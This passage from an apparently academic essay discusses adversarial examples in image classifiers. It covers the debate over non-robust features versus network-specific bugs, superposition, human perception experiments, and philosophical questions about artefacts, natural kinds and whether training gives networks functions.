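When the team used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the outcome reversed. The new network classified 5.8% of test pictures correctly and gave the shifted label to 65.5%. The earlier result therefore depended on making the perturbations with a network that relied on non-robust features.

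The experiment shows that these perturbations exploit more than accidents of one network or its training pictures, since the new network would have learned nothing about other photographs from such accidents. The new network also correctly classified 44% of the images in CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately.

It could also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same kind of data would learn similar non-robust features, so one perturbation would work on many of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the next-class pictures. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original perturbations.

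### Did the labels give the answer away?

With random target labels, the perturbation could very slightly strengthen a pattern that people can see, and a classifier could learn from it because the original classes are spread evenly over the labels and so don't counteract it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for this by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels, so some of the accuracy in that version comes from robust features. With next-class labels it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. The next-class experiment is therefore better evidence, even though the main classifier's accuracy was lower there.

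Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that perturbations aren't needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test set, and had it label the training set. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it labelled wrongly, all of them unperturbed. A new network trained on just these pictures and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

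Wallace also took a network that recognised handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures correctly classified 91.04% of real digits. He concluded that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues was an indirect form of distillation, in which training a new network on an old one's outputs transfers what the old one learned.

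Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to what they had been claiming. The old and new networks can have different designs, so the new one must be learning features from the old one rather than copying its parameters. These features must work on real photographs, or the new network would fail on the test set. They suggest that a half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it has linked green backgrounds with frogs. A new network could then learn the same link from the mislabeled horse, which would help it recognize real frogs.

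This reply seems right about what the perturbed pictures contain. Wallace shows that learning from wrong labels isn't unique to perturbed pictures, but his explanation still requires the old network's answers to contain something the network learned from real examples. There is also a set of perturbed pictures from which distillation fails.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made that set. He trained one network to attack and ten others on the same task. His search minimised the sum of two losses:

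L(f, x, target label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

Here f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. A picture with a low total fools f while the other ten still label it correctly. If the networks share a pattern for "cat", adding that pattern would fool them all, so a picture that fools only f has to rely on something else.

He then tested the pictures on newly trained networks that he had not used in the search. With changes bounded by 8/255, ordinary perturbations fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time and made a new network predict the same target label 52.1% of the time. His perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a new network only 0.8% of the time.

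When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with these pictures, the new network classified only 2.5% of untouched test pictures correctly. It gave the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned, for example, to call birds cats. The attacked network had also given these training pictures their target labels. If its answers were enough to pass on what it had learned, the new network should have learned the real classes.

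With ordinary perturbations of this size, Nakkiran's new network was right on 23.7% of test pictures, still well above chance, and gave the shifted label to 40.4%. Here the network followed the visible patterns more often than the hidden ones. How much a network relies on the hidden patterns evidently depends on the details of the perturbation and the training.

Nakkiran also built a task that he argues has no non-robust features. The pictures are all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve this task and withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel value, where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a deep network on the same task, and after a single pass through the data it was still robust. He kept training until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then reversed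 its answer on almost every test picture, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. Engstrom and colleagues say the team meant to claim only that many perturbed inputs work through useful features, not that all do, so fixing the quirks of individual networks won't make the problem go away. They add that Nakkiran's pictures fit their account of transfer, because a network also learns nothing from the ones that don't transfer.

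Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. He calls it vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. For any robust feature, one can define a fragile one that agrees with it on all natural pictures. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a related construction that adds a useless, fragile pattern to a useful, robust one. The sum counts as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part predicts nothing.

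Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this but say the next-class experiment rules it out. If a perturbation reversed only the useless part of Goh's feature, the useful part would still go with the original class. The new network would then have learned the useful part with the wrong label and failed on real photographs. The experiments therefore support a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

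### Do other ways of training use the same patterns?

All these networks learned from labelled pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the non-robust features are useful to networks trained without labels, using three training methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches. A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

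They made one set of pictures with the robust features of a network trained on labelled data and another with its non-robust features. They trained networks on each set by four methods (the three above plus ordinary training with labels), then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned. They scored each method by dividing the resulting accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest scores were 0.672 and 0.134.

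Similarly, perturbed pictures transferred well between networks of different designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that are useful for one way of training. They compare them to backdoors, meaningless marks that someone plants in training pictures to trigger a label. But a planted mark predicts the label only because someone put it there, whereas the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues predict labels on ordinary photographs. The 2023 results don't contradict that, but they show that these patterns aren't a general part of what any good learner finds in a picture. A checkerboard that happens to go with "panda" helps a network that must output "panda", but it may be of little use to one that has to fill in a missing ear.

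### How common is each kind?

Some perturbed inputs, then, carry patterns that predict the target class on real photographs, and others exploit a quirk of one trained network. Crawford and colleagues call the quirk-based ones adversarial bugs and devised a way to estimate how many there are. They assume that networks trained in the same way from different random starting points learn much the same features but have different quirks. The measure works like this:

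1. Train the network to be attacked, and four more that differ only in their random starting point.
2. Perturb a picture until the attacked network outputs the target label.
3. Show the original and the perturbed picture to the other four networks, and average their probabilities for each picture.
4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averaged lists of probabilities. It is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they diverge.
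5. Divide by the average distance between natural pictures of the two classes.

Suppose natural gibbons and natural pandas are typically 0.8 apart. If a perturbed gibbon is 0.76 from its original, the measure is 0.76/0.8 = 0.95, so the perturbation changes the four other networks' responses nearly as much as replacing a real gibbon with a real panda would. If the distance is only 0.02, the measure is 0.025. The perturbation then barely affects the other networks, so it is probably a bug.

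To check the measure, Crawford and colleagues first repeated Nakkiran's retraining experiment. New networks trained on ordinary perturbations reached 62.0% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 pictures when the target labels were random and 33.4% when they were next-class labels. With perturbations designed not to transfer, the accuracies were 11.3% and 7.8%.

The other check used augmentations, the small random changes that programmers apply to pictures during training so that a network doesn't depend on exact positions or colours. These included mirror flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and shifts in colour. A feature that the network learned with these changes should survive them. The team perturbed test pictures by up to 16/255, applied the augmentations and ran the attacked network on the results. Ordinary perturbed pictures kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Of the ones designed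 not to transfer, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the label of the original picture. The augmentations therefore undo most bugs, while the other imitations survive about as well as one would expect of features the network had learned.

The team then measured ordinary perturbations at several strengths on CIFAR-10. The last two columns divide the successful ones at a value of 0.10:

| Network | Bound | Correct under attack | Below 0.10 (mostly bugs) | 0.10 or above |
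|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% | 57.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

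The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds. With a cutoff of 0.01, the share of bugs at 1/255 on the ordinary network is 23.1% instead of 64.3%. But the trend is the same at any cutoff. The weakest attacks rely heavily on bugs, and at 8/255, a common strength in this research, the search adds or removes shared features almost every time. On a set of house-number photographs, 10.3% of successful perturbations at 8/255 were still below 0.10.

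This is probably because exploiting a bug takes a smaller change to the image than manipulating a feature. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the smallest change that manipulated shared features averaged 0.013, or a little over three brightness steps. Smaller changes can often exploit only bugs. When larger changes are allowed, the gradient mostly leads to features, presumably because features shaped the loss during training. Bugs still exist at higher strengths, as the augmentation test at 16/255 shows, but finding them takes a deliberate search.

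A training method called sharpness-aware minimisation gives further evidence that these are separate weaknesses. It looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. On CIFAR-10 it removed many of the bugs, cutting the share below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255 and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. But it left the features as fragile as before. The smallest change that manipulated them was still 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

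All of this assumes that separately trained networks share features. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some designs and data, particularly where training runs give very different results. Under this measure, a pattern that predicts the label would count as a bug if only one network in five learned it.

### Features that share space

Neither account says how a network stores its features, and work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this matters too. A layer of a network holds its information as a list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space. If the network stores more features than it has dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads off one feature j, it gets

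aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is how active the feature really is, and the sum adds up interference from every other active feature i. Each vⱼ · vᵢ is the overlap between two directions. Natural pictures activate only a few features at once, so the interference is usually small. But suppose that 50 unrelated features each overlap with "panda" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the reading for "panda", without adding anything that belongs to pandas.

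*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an artificial task. Each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so the researchers could recompute it after any change to the input. When the network's middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful perturbation. When the layer was narrower, perturbations succeeded, and they matched the direction the overlaps predicted with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical.

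The same task gives another explanation of transfer, which is that separately trained networks can arrange their features similarly. When the pieces of evidence were independent, the networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When the evidence for some classes tended to occur together in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of co-occurrence linked all the classes, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

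The evidence from photographs is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. A perturbation that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also moved the output towards "ship" and away from "horse", as the overlaps between those classes predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this analysis covers only overlaps in the output layer and doesn't recover the features stored in earlier layers.

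Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They used small networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. The more features a network stored per dimension, the more vulnerable it was, and adversarial training reduced the number it stored. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, perturbed pictures activated about 2.8 times as many features as clean ones in the last group of layers. But nobody has a way to control superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

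Ilyas and colleagues would expect an imitation panda to contain a faint pattern that real pandas have. If superposition is a large part of the explanation, the perturbation may instead activate many features that the network learned from photographs of other things, in a combination that no real photograph produces. Gorton and Lewis think this is compatible with the next-class experiment, because the features in the mixture are useful and a new network can learn from them. Stevinson and colleagues add that a feature may not be fragile in itself. The same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to everything relevant to the decision, and fragile in one that doesn't.

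## Can people see what the network sees in them?

The altered picture of a gibbon seems to resemble a panda only to the network. But looking at it is a poor test of whether people can see the resemblance too, because people name the most obvious thing in a picture and may not mention fainter resemblances. Psychologists have tried to bring these out by making people choose between labels or by showing them a picture only for an instant.

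### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. Seven of their eight experiments had 200 participants each, and the other had 400. The first used 48 fooling images that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants saw each image with AlexNet's label and one drawn at random from the other images' labels. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

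Later experiments made the choice harder. One offered AlexNet's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. Another showed all 48 labels together. A variant did not mention the machine and just asked "What is this?", with nearly the same results. The remaining experiments used altered digits, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, pictures that look like television static, and computer models of objects, such as an orange whose texture makes a network label it a power drill.

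Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people did better than chance, which can make weak agreement look strong. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network about once, so two matches are enough to beat chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network. They then worked out the average agreement from the same data:

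| Pictures | Labels or pictures to choose from | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
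| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Models of objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

People can tell a little about what the network responds to. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched AlexNet on even half the pictures. A few pictures produced much of the agreement, including one that plainly looks like a chain-link fence.

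In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether people would choose the network's label when the other options fit the image too. One fooling image contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". The experimenters offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten images with alternatives like these, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had all 1,000 labels available and was more than 99% confident in its answer. People evidently used colours and shapes to rule out some labels, but these features didn't lead them to a single answer.

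In another experiment, the team made new static-like images by a standard method, and people agreed with the networks no more often than they would by chance. The team also picked images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were plausible, people still agreed with the networks less often than they would by chance. A pattern can therefore be common to many networks without being one that people use.

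Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the well-known altered panda. They suggest that this may be a limit of eyesight, since the change is often too small for a monitor to display. Dujmović and colleagues don't think eyesight is the main explanation, because the same algorithm produces some images that people can decipher and others that they can't. Some attacks also change only a picture's colours or an object's pose, which networks rely on and people can see but ignore.

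### Can the same pictures mislead people?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to change what people see instead of asking them to guess. Their method had four steps:

1. Take ten image classifiers, and give each of them an extra first layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does.
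2. Compute a change that makes the classifiers label a cat "dog", or the reverse. Each pixel value may move by up to 32 brightness steps, which is visible but leaves the cat recognisable.
3. Show the picture to a person for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise that interrupt further processing.
4. Have the person press one of two buttons, for "cat" or "dog".

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), the 38 participants also saw comparison pictures in which only the changes were turned upside down. These flipped changes had almost no effect on networks. The participants' error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the changes were the right way up.

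Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the changes had simply hidden parts of the cat by including trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they altered a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and made people choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the target more than half the time, as they did when the choice was between spider and snake or broccoli and cabbage. The altered pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time.

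Veerabadran and colleagues found a weaker effect that doesn't depend on people being rushed. They showed people two versions of the same picture side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. With changes of only two brightness steps, people picked the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time, which is reliably above guessing but only by two points. A network that had played no part in making the pictures picked that version 85.3% of the time.

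Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people may resist these pictures because the brain has feedback connections, which need time to act and which the networks lack. If so, people's mistakes might look more like a network's when people see a picture more briefly. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, tested this with exposures from 8 to 267 milliseconds. Their pictures included noisy and blurred photographs, but no adversarial ones. They measured how much more often people and networks fail on the same pictures than their error rates alone would predict, on a scale from 0 (no more often) to 1 (always). The score never rose above 0.4, the value already known from longer exposures. So the networks don't appear to be good models of even the first moments of human vision.

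Changes to an image affect people much more when an adversarially trained network guides them than when an ordinary network does. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs towards one of nine kinds of animal and showed each for 200 milliseconds. When an adversarially trained network guided the changes, people reported the target animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When an ordinary network guided them, people were no more likely to report the target animal. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a similar difference between the two kinds of network when researchers use them to model human brain scans.

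These changes were fairly large, about 20 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks on one robust model often changed what people saw even within the usual limit of 8 steps. Benchmarks count these pictures as successful attacks, even though people and the network give the same answer, because the scoring is based on the assumption that such small changes can't affect what people see.

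Robust networks still don't classify pictures as people do. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, described earlier, two robust classifiers disagreed about every picture. Even where all ten viewers chose the same label, each classifier agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time. The design didn't force agreement to be this low, since the team calculated that a classifier with human-like judgements would have agreed with people about 86% to 88% of the time. The changes Gaziv and colleagues found show that people and robust networks share some sensitivities, but not that they agree on which pictures show dogs.

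### Looking like a dog without looking like it is one

A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Zhou and Firestone think this explains why a network's labels for fooling images seem so strange. The golden blob looks more like a bagel than a baseball, but it doesn't appear to be a bagel. Neither the network nor the participants could separate these two judgements, because both had to choose a label from a list.

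A network with a fixed list of labels can't show the difference between looking like a dog and being one if its only output is one score per object. A low score for "dog" might mean the picture shows a cloud shaped like a dog or a real dog that is blurred. Adding a label for "none of these" would let the network reject the cloud, but the output still wouldn't show that the cloud looks like a dog. The network would need separate outputs for "looks like a dog" and "is a dog", as well as training pictures for which the two answers differ, such as pictures of dog-shaped clouds, toys and statues.

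A model that answers in text can express this, but it may not. When researchers altered photographs to fool commercial models, as described earlier, the models often described the target picture.

The distinction works well for the golden blob, which people can see as bagel-like, but less well for the altered gibbon. The gibbon doesn't look like a panda to people in either sense, so a network with both outputs might get both wrong.

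### Neither signal nor noise

In the dispute over non-robust features, the two main possibilities were that the network has found a real pattern in the data or that it is responding to an accident of its own training. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests a third in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which is that some of these patterns may be artefacts. An artefact is a regular, repeatable pattern that comes from the way an instrument processes what it receives, such as the flare that a bright light leaves in a photograph.

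The Doppler effect shows how an artefact can be both informative and misleading. Suppose a train's horn sounds at 400 hertz and the train moves at a tenth of the speed of sound. A person on the platform hears about 444 hertz as the train approaches and 364 hertz as it leaves. Someone who didn't know about the effect would wrongly conclude that the horn had changed its note, but someone who did could use the shift to calculate the train's speed.

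The Gibbs overshoot is closer to what happens inside a network, because a calculation produces it. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to +1, the sum overshoots to about 1.18 before it settles. Adding more waves squeezes this peak closer to the jump but never removes it. The peak is a good sign of where the jump is, so it could help someone time heartbeats in an electrical recording, but it would mislead someone who needs to know the voltage.

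Likewise, a pattern inside the panda network could be a good guide to pandas in ordinary photographs but a bad one in altered pictures. Nobody can tell how far to trust the pattern without knowing where it comes from, so Buckner wants a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce.

One way to look for artefacts is to apply several methods to the same data, since a pattern that only one method picks up may come from that method. The finding that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained without labels is some evidence for Buckner's suggestion, but it isn't decisive, because a real pattern might also be useless for filling in missing parts of a picture. Interference between features that share space in a network is perhaps a better candidate for an artefact, since it comes from how the network stores information.

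### Green, grue and natural kinds

Even if a pattern is real, it may not be the right kind of pattern to rely on. Buckner connects this issue to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some chosen future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence thus seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims predict different colours after the date.

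The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because we start with "green" and "blue", so the date doesn't show that "grue" is more artificial than "green". If we started with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it), we would need the date to define "green" as grue before it and bleen after it. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in how we classify things, which might be an accident of history.

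W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped our senses to notice certain likenesses because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. On his account, this gives us some reason to trust our sense of similarity as a first guide to natural kinds, the philosophical term for groupings that really exist in the world.

Buckner points out that this reply defends the patterns people notice without showing that other patterns are unreliable. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually give up our inborn sense of similarity and keep whatever predicts best. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor and can see real differences between feathers that most people can't. A network's non-robust features might be real too, or they might be artefacts, and we can't tell which from people's inability to see them.

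Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, makes a related argument about scientific discovery. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language, and researchers use its name for networks that succeed through features that won't work beyond the data at hand. Boge uses "the Actually Smart Hans Problem" for the opposite case, in which a network succeeds through features that work on new data but for which people have no concept. His main example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition it was as accurate as laboratory measurement for about two thirds of the test proteins, but it didn't give researchers a comparable understanding of why proteins fold as they do.

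Boge doesn't think that such networks have concepts. In his sense, a concept is fairly stable and can be revised and combined with others. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine concepts. Networks instead have what he calls functional concept proxies, parts that function like concepts but fail in circumstances where real concepts wouldn't. The panda network plausibly has a proxy for "panda" that works on ordinary photographs and fails on the altered gibbon. On Boge's view, then, a network can be right for reasons no one understands, but it may still be wrong about some pictures that fit those reasons.

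### An explanation and an attack can be the same calculation

Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan. One way to explain the decision is to find the smallest change to the application that would have reversed it: "Your income was £30,000. With an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan." Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that it has the same formula as an adversarial example:

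minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f is the classifier, y′ is the answer wanted instead of the original answer, and d measures the size of the change. Solving this gives an explanation if x is a loan application, and a mimic if x is a photograph of a gibbon and y′ is "panda".

The researchers who proposed counterfactual explanations had noticed their similarity to adversarial examples but gave two reasons for treating them differently. They argued that adversarial changes usually affect too many inputs at once and that the altered pictures couldn't really occur. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel can often fool a network, but it explains nothing. Altered pictures can also really occur, since they can still fool a network after someone prints and photographs them. Browne and Swift think the difference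 is that people know what income means and why it might matter for a loan, whereas the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself.

This supports the idea that adversarial examples look absurd partly because of how people understand the inputs. If someone could describe the altered pixels in terms people understood, the change might explain why the network answered "panda", but the answer would still be wrong. Browne and Swift themselves distinguish a prediction, which the facts can show to be wrong, from a decision that creates the facts. A program that approves a loan gives the applicant a loan, but a network that labels a gibbon "panda" doesn't change what the animal is.

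### Are they mistakes only by human standards?

Elsayed and colleagues argue that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake, and that making a mistake isn't the same as disagreeing with human judgement. If it were, there could be no adversarial examples for people. A program that tests whether numbers are prime should give the correct answer, even if most people in a hurry would give another. Similarly, a photograph shows a gibbon because a gibbon was in front of the camera, and it would still show a gibbon if everyone thought it was a panda.

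Human judgement matters more in other cases. An altered photograph is no longer an exact record of a real scene, so Elsayed and colleagues assume that a small change doesn't affect the correct label. That assumption is safe for the gibbon, but less safe when the change is large enough to make most people see another animal. With handwriting, the correct label may depend entirely on what people read. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used nearly 20,000 digits, generated near the boundaries between networks' classes, to study how 246 people differ in reading them. If half the readers see a 4 and half see a 9, the digit may have no correct label.

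People set the standard for the gibbon picture in that they chose pandas as the thing to find. Given that choice, "panda" is the wrong label whatever anyone sees in the picture. It might be the right label by another standard, such as "contains a pattern that usually goes with pandas", even if people can't see the pattern. But the network's response to the pattern doesn't show that finding it is what the network is for, so that standard needs some other support.

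## Does training give a system a function at all?

A network can fail by the standard of its own history only if that history gave it a function. Philosophers developed the selected-effects theory mainly for things like hearts and wings, which natural selection shaped over many generations. Training adjusts a single list of numbers, often within days, so it may not be the kind of history that gives a system a function.

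### What the theory requires

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a rough definition on which a thing can get the function of doing F in two ways. One way is to be a copy of earlier things that did F partly because of the copied features, and to exist because they did F. Hearts get the function of pumping this way.

The other way a thing can get a function is from whatever produced it. Suppose a machine cuts keys from a code, and its function is to get locks open by making keys that fit them. A new key has the function of opening its lock, even if no key ever had that shape before. If the machine cuts a key wrong, the key won't turn, but its function is still to open that lock. Millikan calls these derived functions.

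Both routes depend on the past, and Millikan's reason is that a malformed heart, like one in cardiac arrest, is still for pumping. It belongs in the same category as working hearts because it shares their origin. Its membership can't depend on what it is able to do. It can't depend on resemblance either, since a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar isn't an oar, while a can opener built on a new principle is a can opener even if it resembles no earlier one and doesn't work. Nor can it depend on what things of that kind typically do, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate.

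### The argument for trained networks

The argument that training gives functions has two premises:

1. Training keeps some of a network's parameter settings because of their effects.
2. If something persists because of its effects, it has the function of producing them.
3. So some trained parameter settings have functions.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends a more careful version, using AlexNet as an example. A picture of a panda may produce a certain pattern of activity in AlexNet. Because this pattern correlates with pandas, training tends to preserve the settings that lead from it to the label "panda". Butlin concludes that AlexNet has the function of classifying images.

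He finds five elements in every process of selection or learning that gives functions:

| Element | Natural selection | Training the panda network |
|---|---|---|
| Something whose features can persist or change | A population and its traits | The network and its parameters |
| An environment | The habitat | The training program and its labelled pictures |
| Inputs from the environment | The conditions each generation faces | The pictures |
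| Outputs that affect the environment | What the organisms do | The scores for each label |
| Feedback that determines which features persist | The number of offspring | The loss and its slopes |

The comparison with animals is weakest for outputs. An animal's behaviour can change what happens to it next, but the panda network's scores affect only the feedback it receives, not which picture comes next. Butlin thinks affecting the feedback is enough for a function, though not for a goal.

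### Does gradient descent select anything?

Natural selection acts on competing variants. Striped and stripeless zebras both existed, and the striped ones left more offspring. Gradient descent, the training procedure described earlier, usually has only one network to work on. Suppose one of the network's parameters is 0.50, the slope of the loss there is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. Training lowers the parameter by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, to 0.48. The program makes this change because it calculated that a lower value would reduce the loss, not because a rival network with the value 0.48 had already done better.

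In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat the training of language models as a form of artificial selection. They discuss a related difference, which is that mutations are random, whereas training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. They don't think this matters, because either process lets us distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the missing rivals.

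A better answer considers what happens after the step, when the network uses 0.48 on more pictures and training uses the slope to change the value again if another would do better. If a value stays roughly the same through thousands of further steps, that is because its effects leave little to correct. So the premise is plausible for a value that has survived repeated correction, though false for one that has just appeared.

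However, not every parameter that survives training has a function. A parameter that has no effect on the loss has a slope of zero, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. It persists, but not because of its effects, which means it has no function. Because each parameter's effect depends on the others, it makes more sense to assign a function to a group of parameters, such as those that connect the panda pattern to the label, than to a single one.

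Real competition could also produce nearly the same step as gradient descent. A programmer could make thousands of copies of the network, change each at random by a tiny amount and measure the loss. She could then average the changes, weighting each by how much it lowered the loss, with a negative weight for any change that raised it. With enough copies, the average points in nearly the same direction as gradient descent. It would be odd if this contest could give the settings it produced a function but a calculation that replaced it could not. Still, someone who thinks that only actual history matters could accept that difference.

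### Does a function require copying?

Even if training keeps settings because of their effects, it doesn't obviously copy them. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a trait can have a function without being copied. On his theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to be reproduced or retained, in preference to alternatives, within a population. Connections between nerve cells don't have offspring, but the brain keeps some and loses others. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one, and so keep crying that way.

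Garson argues that people accept the selected-effects theory for three reasons: it separates functions from lucky accidents, it explains why a trait exists, and it allows for malfunction. A theory that includes traits retained without being copied also does all three, so he sees no reason to require copying.

One objection is that rocks on a beach would then have functions. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but no one thinks a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson therefore requires a population, which he defines as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Rocks that erode side by side mostly don't do this. Critics call the requirement arbitrary or unfit for its purpose, and Garson replies to them in *Functions and Populations* (2024).

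Patterns inside a single network may meet Garson's condition. In the earlier example, a network could recognise pandas by their eye patches or by a faint checkerboard. If it already gets nearly every label right from the checkerboard, a standard loss that approaches zero as the answers improve leaves little to correct. The slopes that would have strengthened its response to the eye patches therefore shrink. The two responses affect each other's chances of being strengthened, even within one network. This extends Garson's theory beyond its stated purpose, since he offers it as an account of biological functions and not of artefacts.

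Developers also often train several networks and keep the one that does best on new pictures. This is ordinary selection, but it explains only why they kept one finished network instead of another, not why that network has the settings it does.

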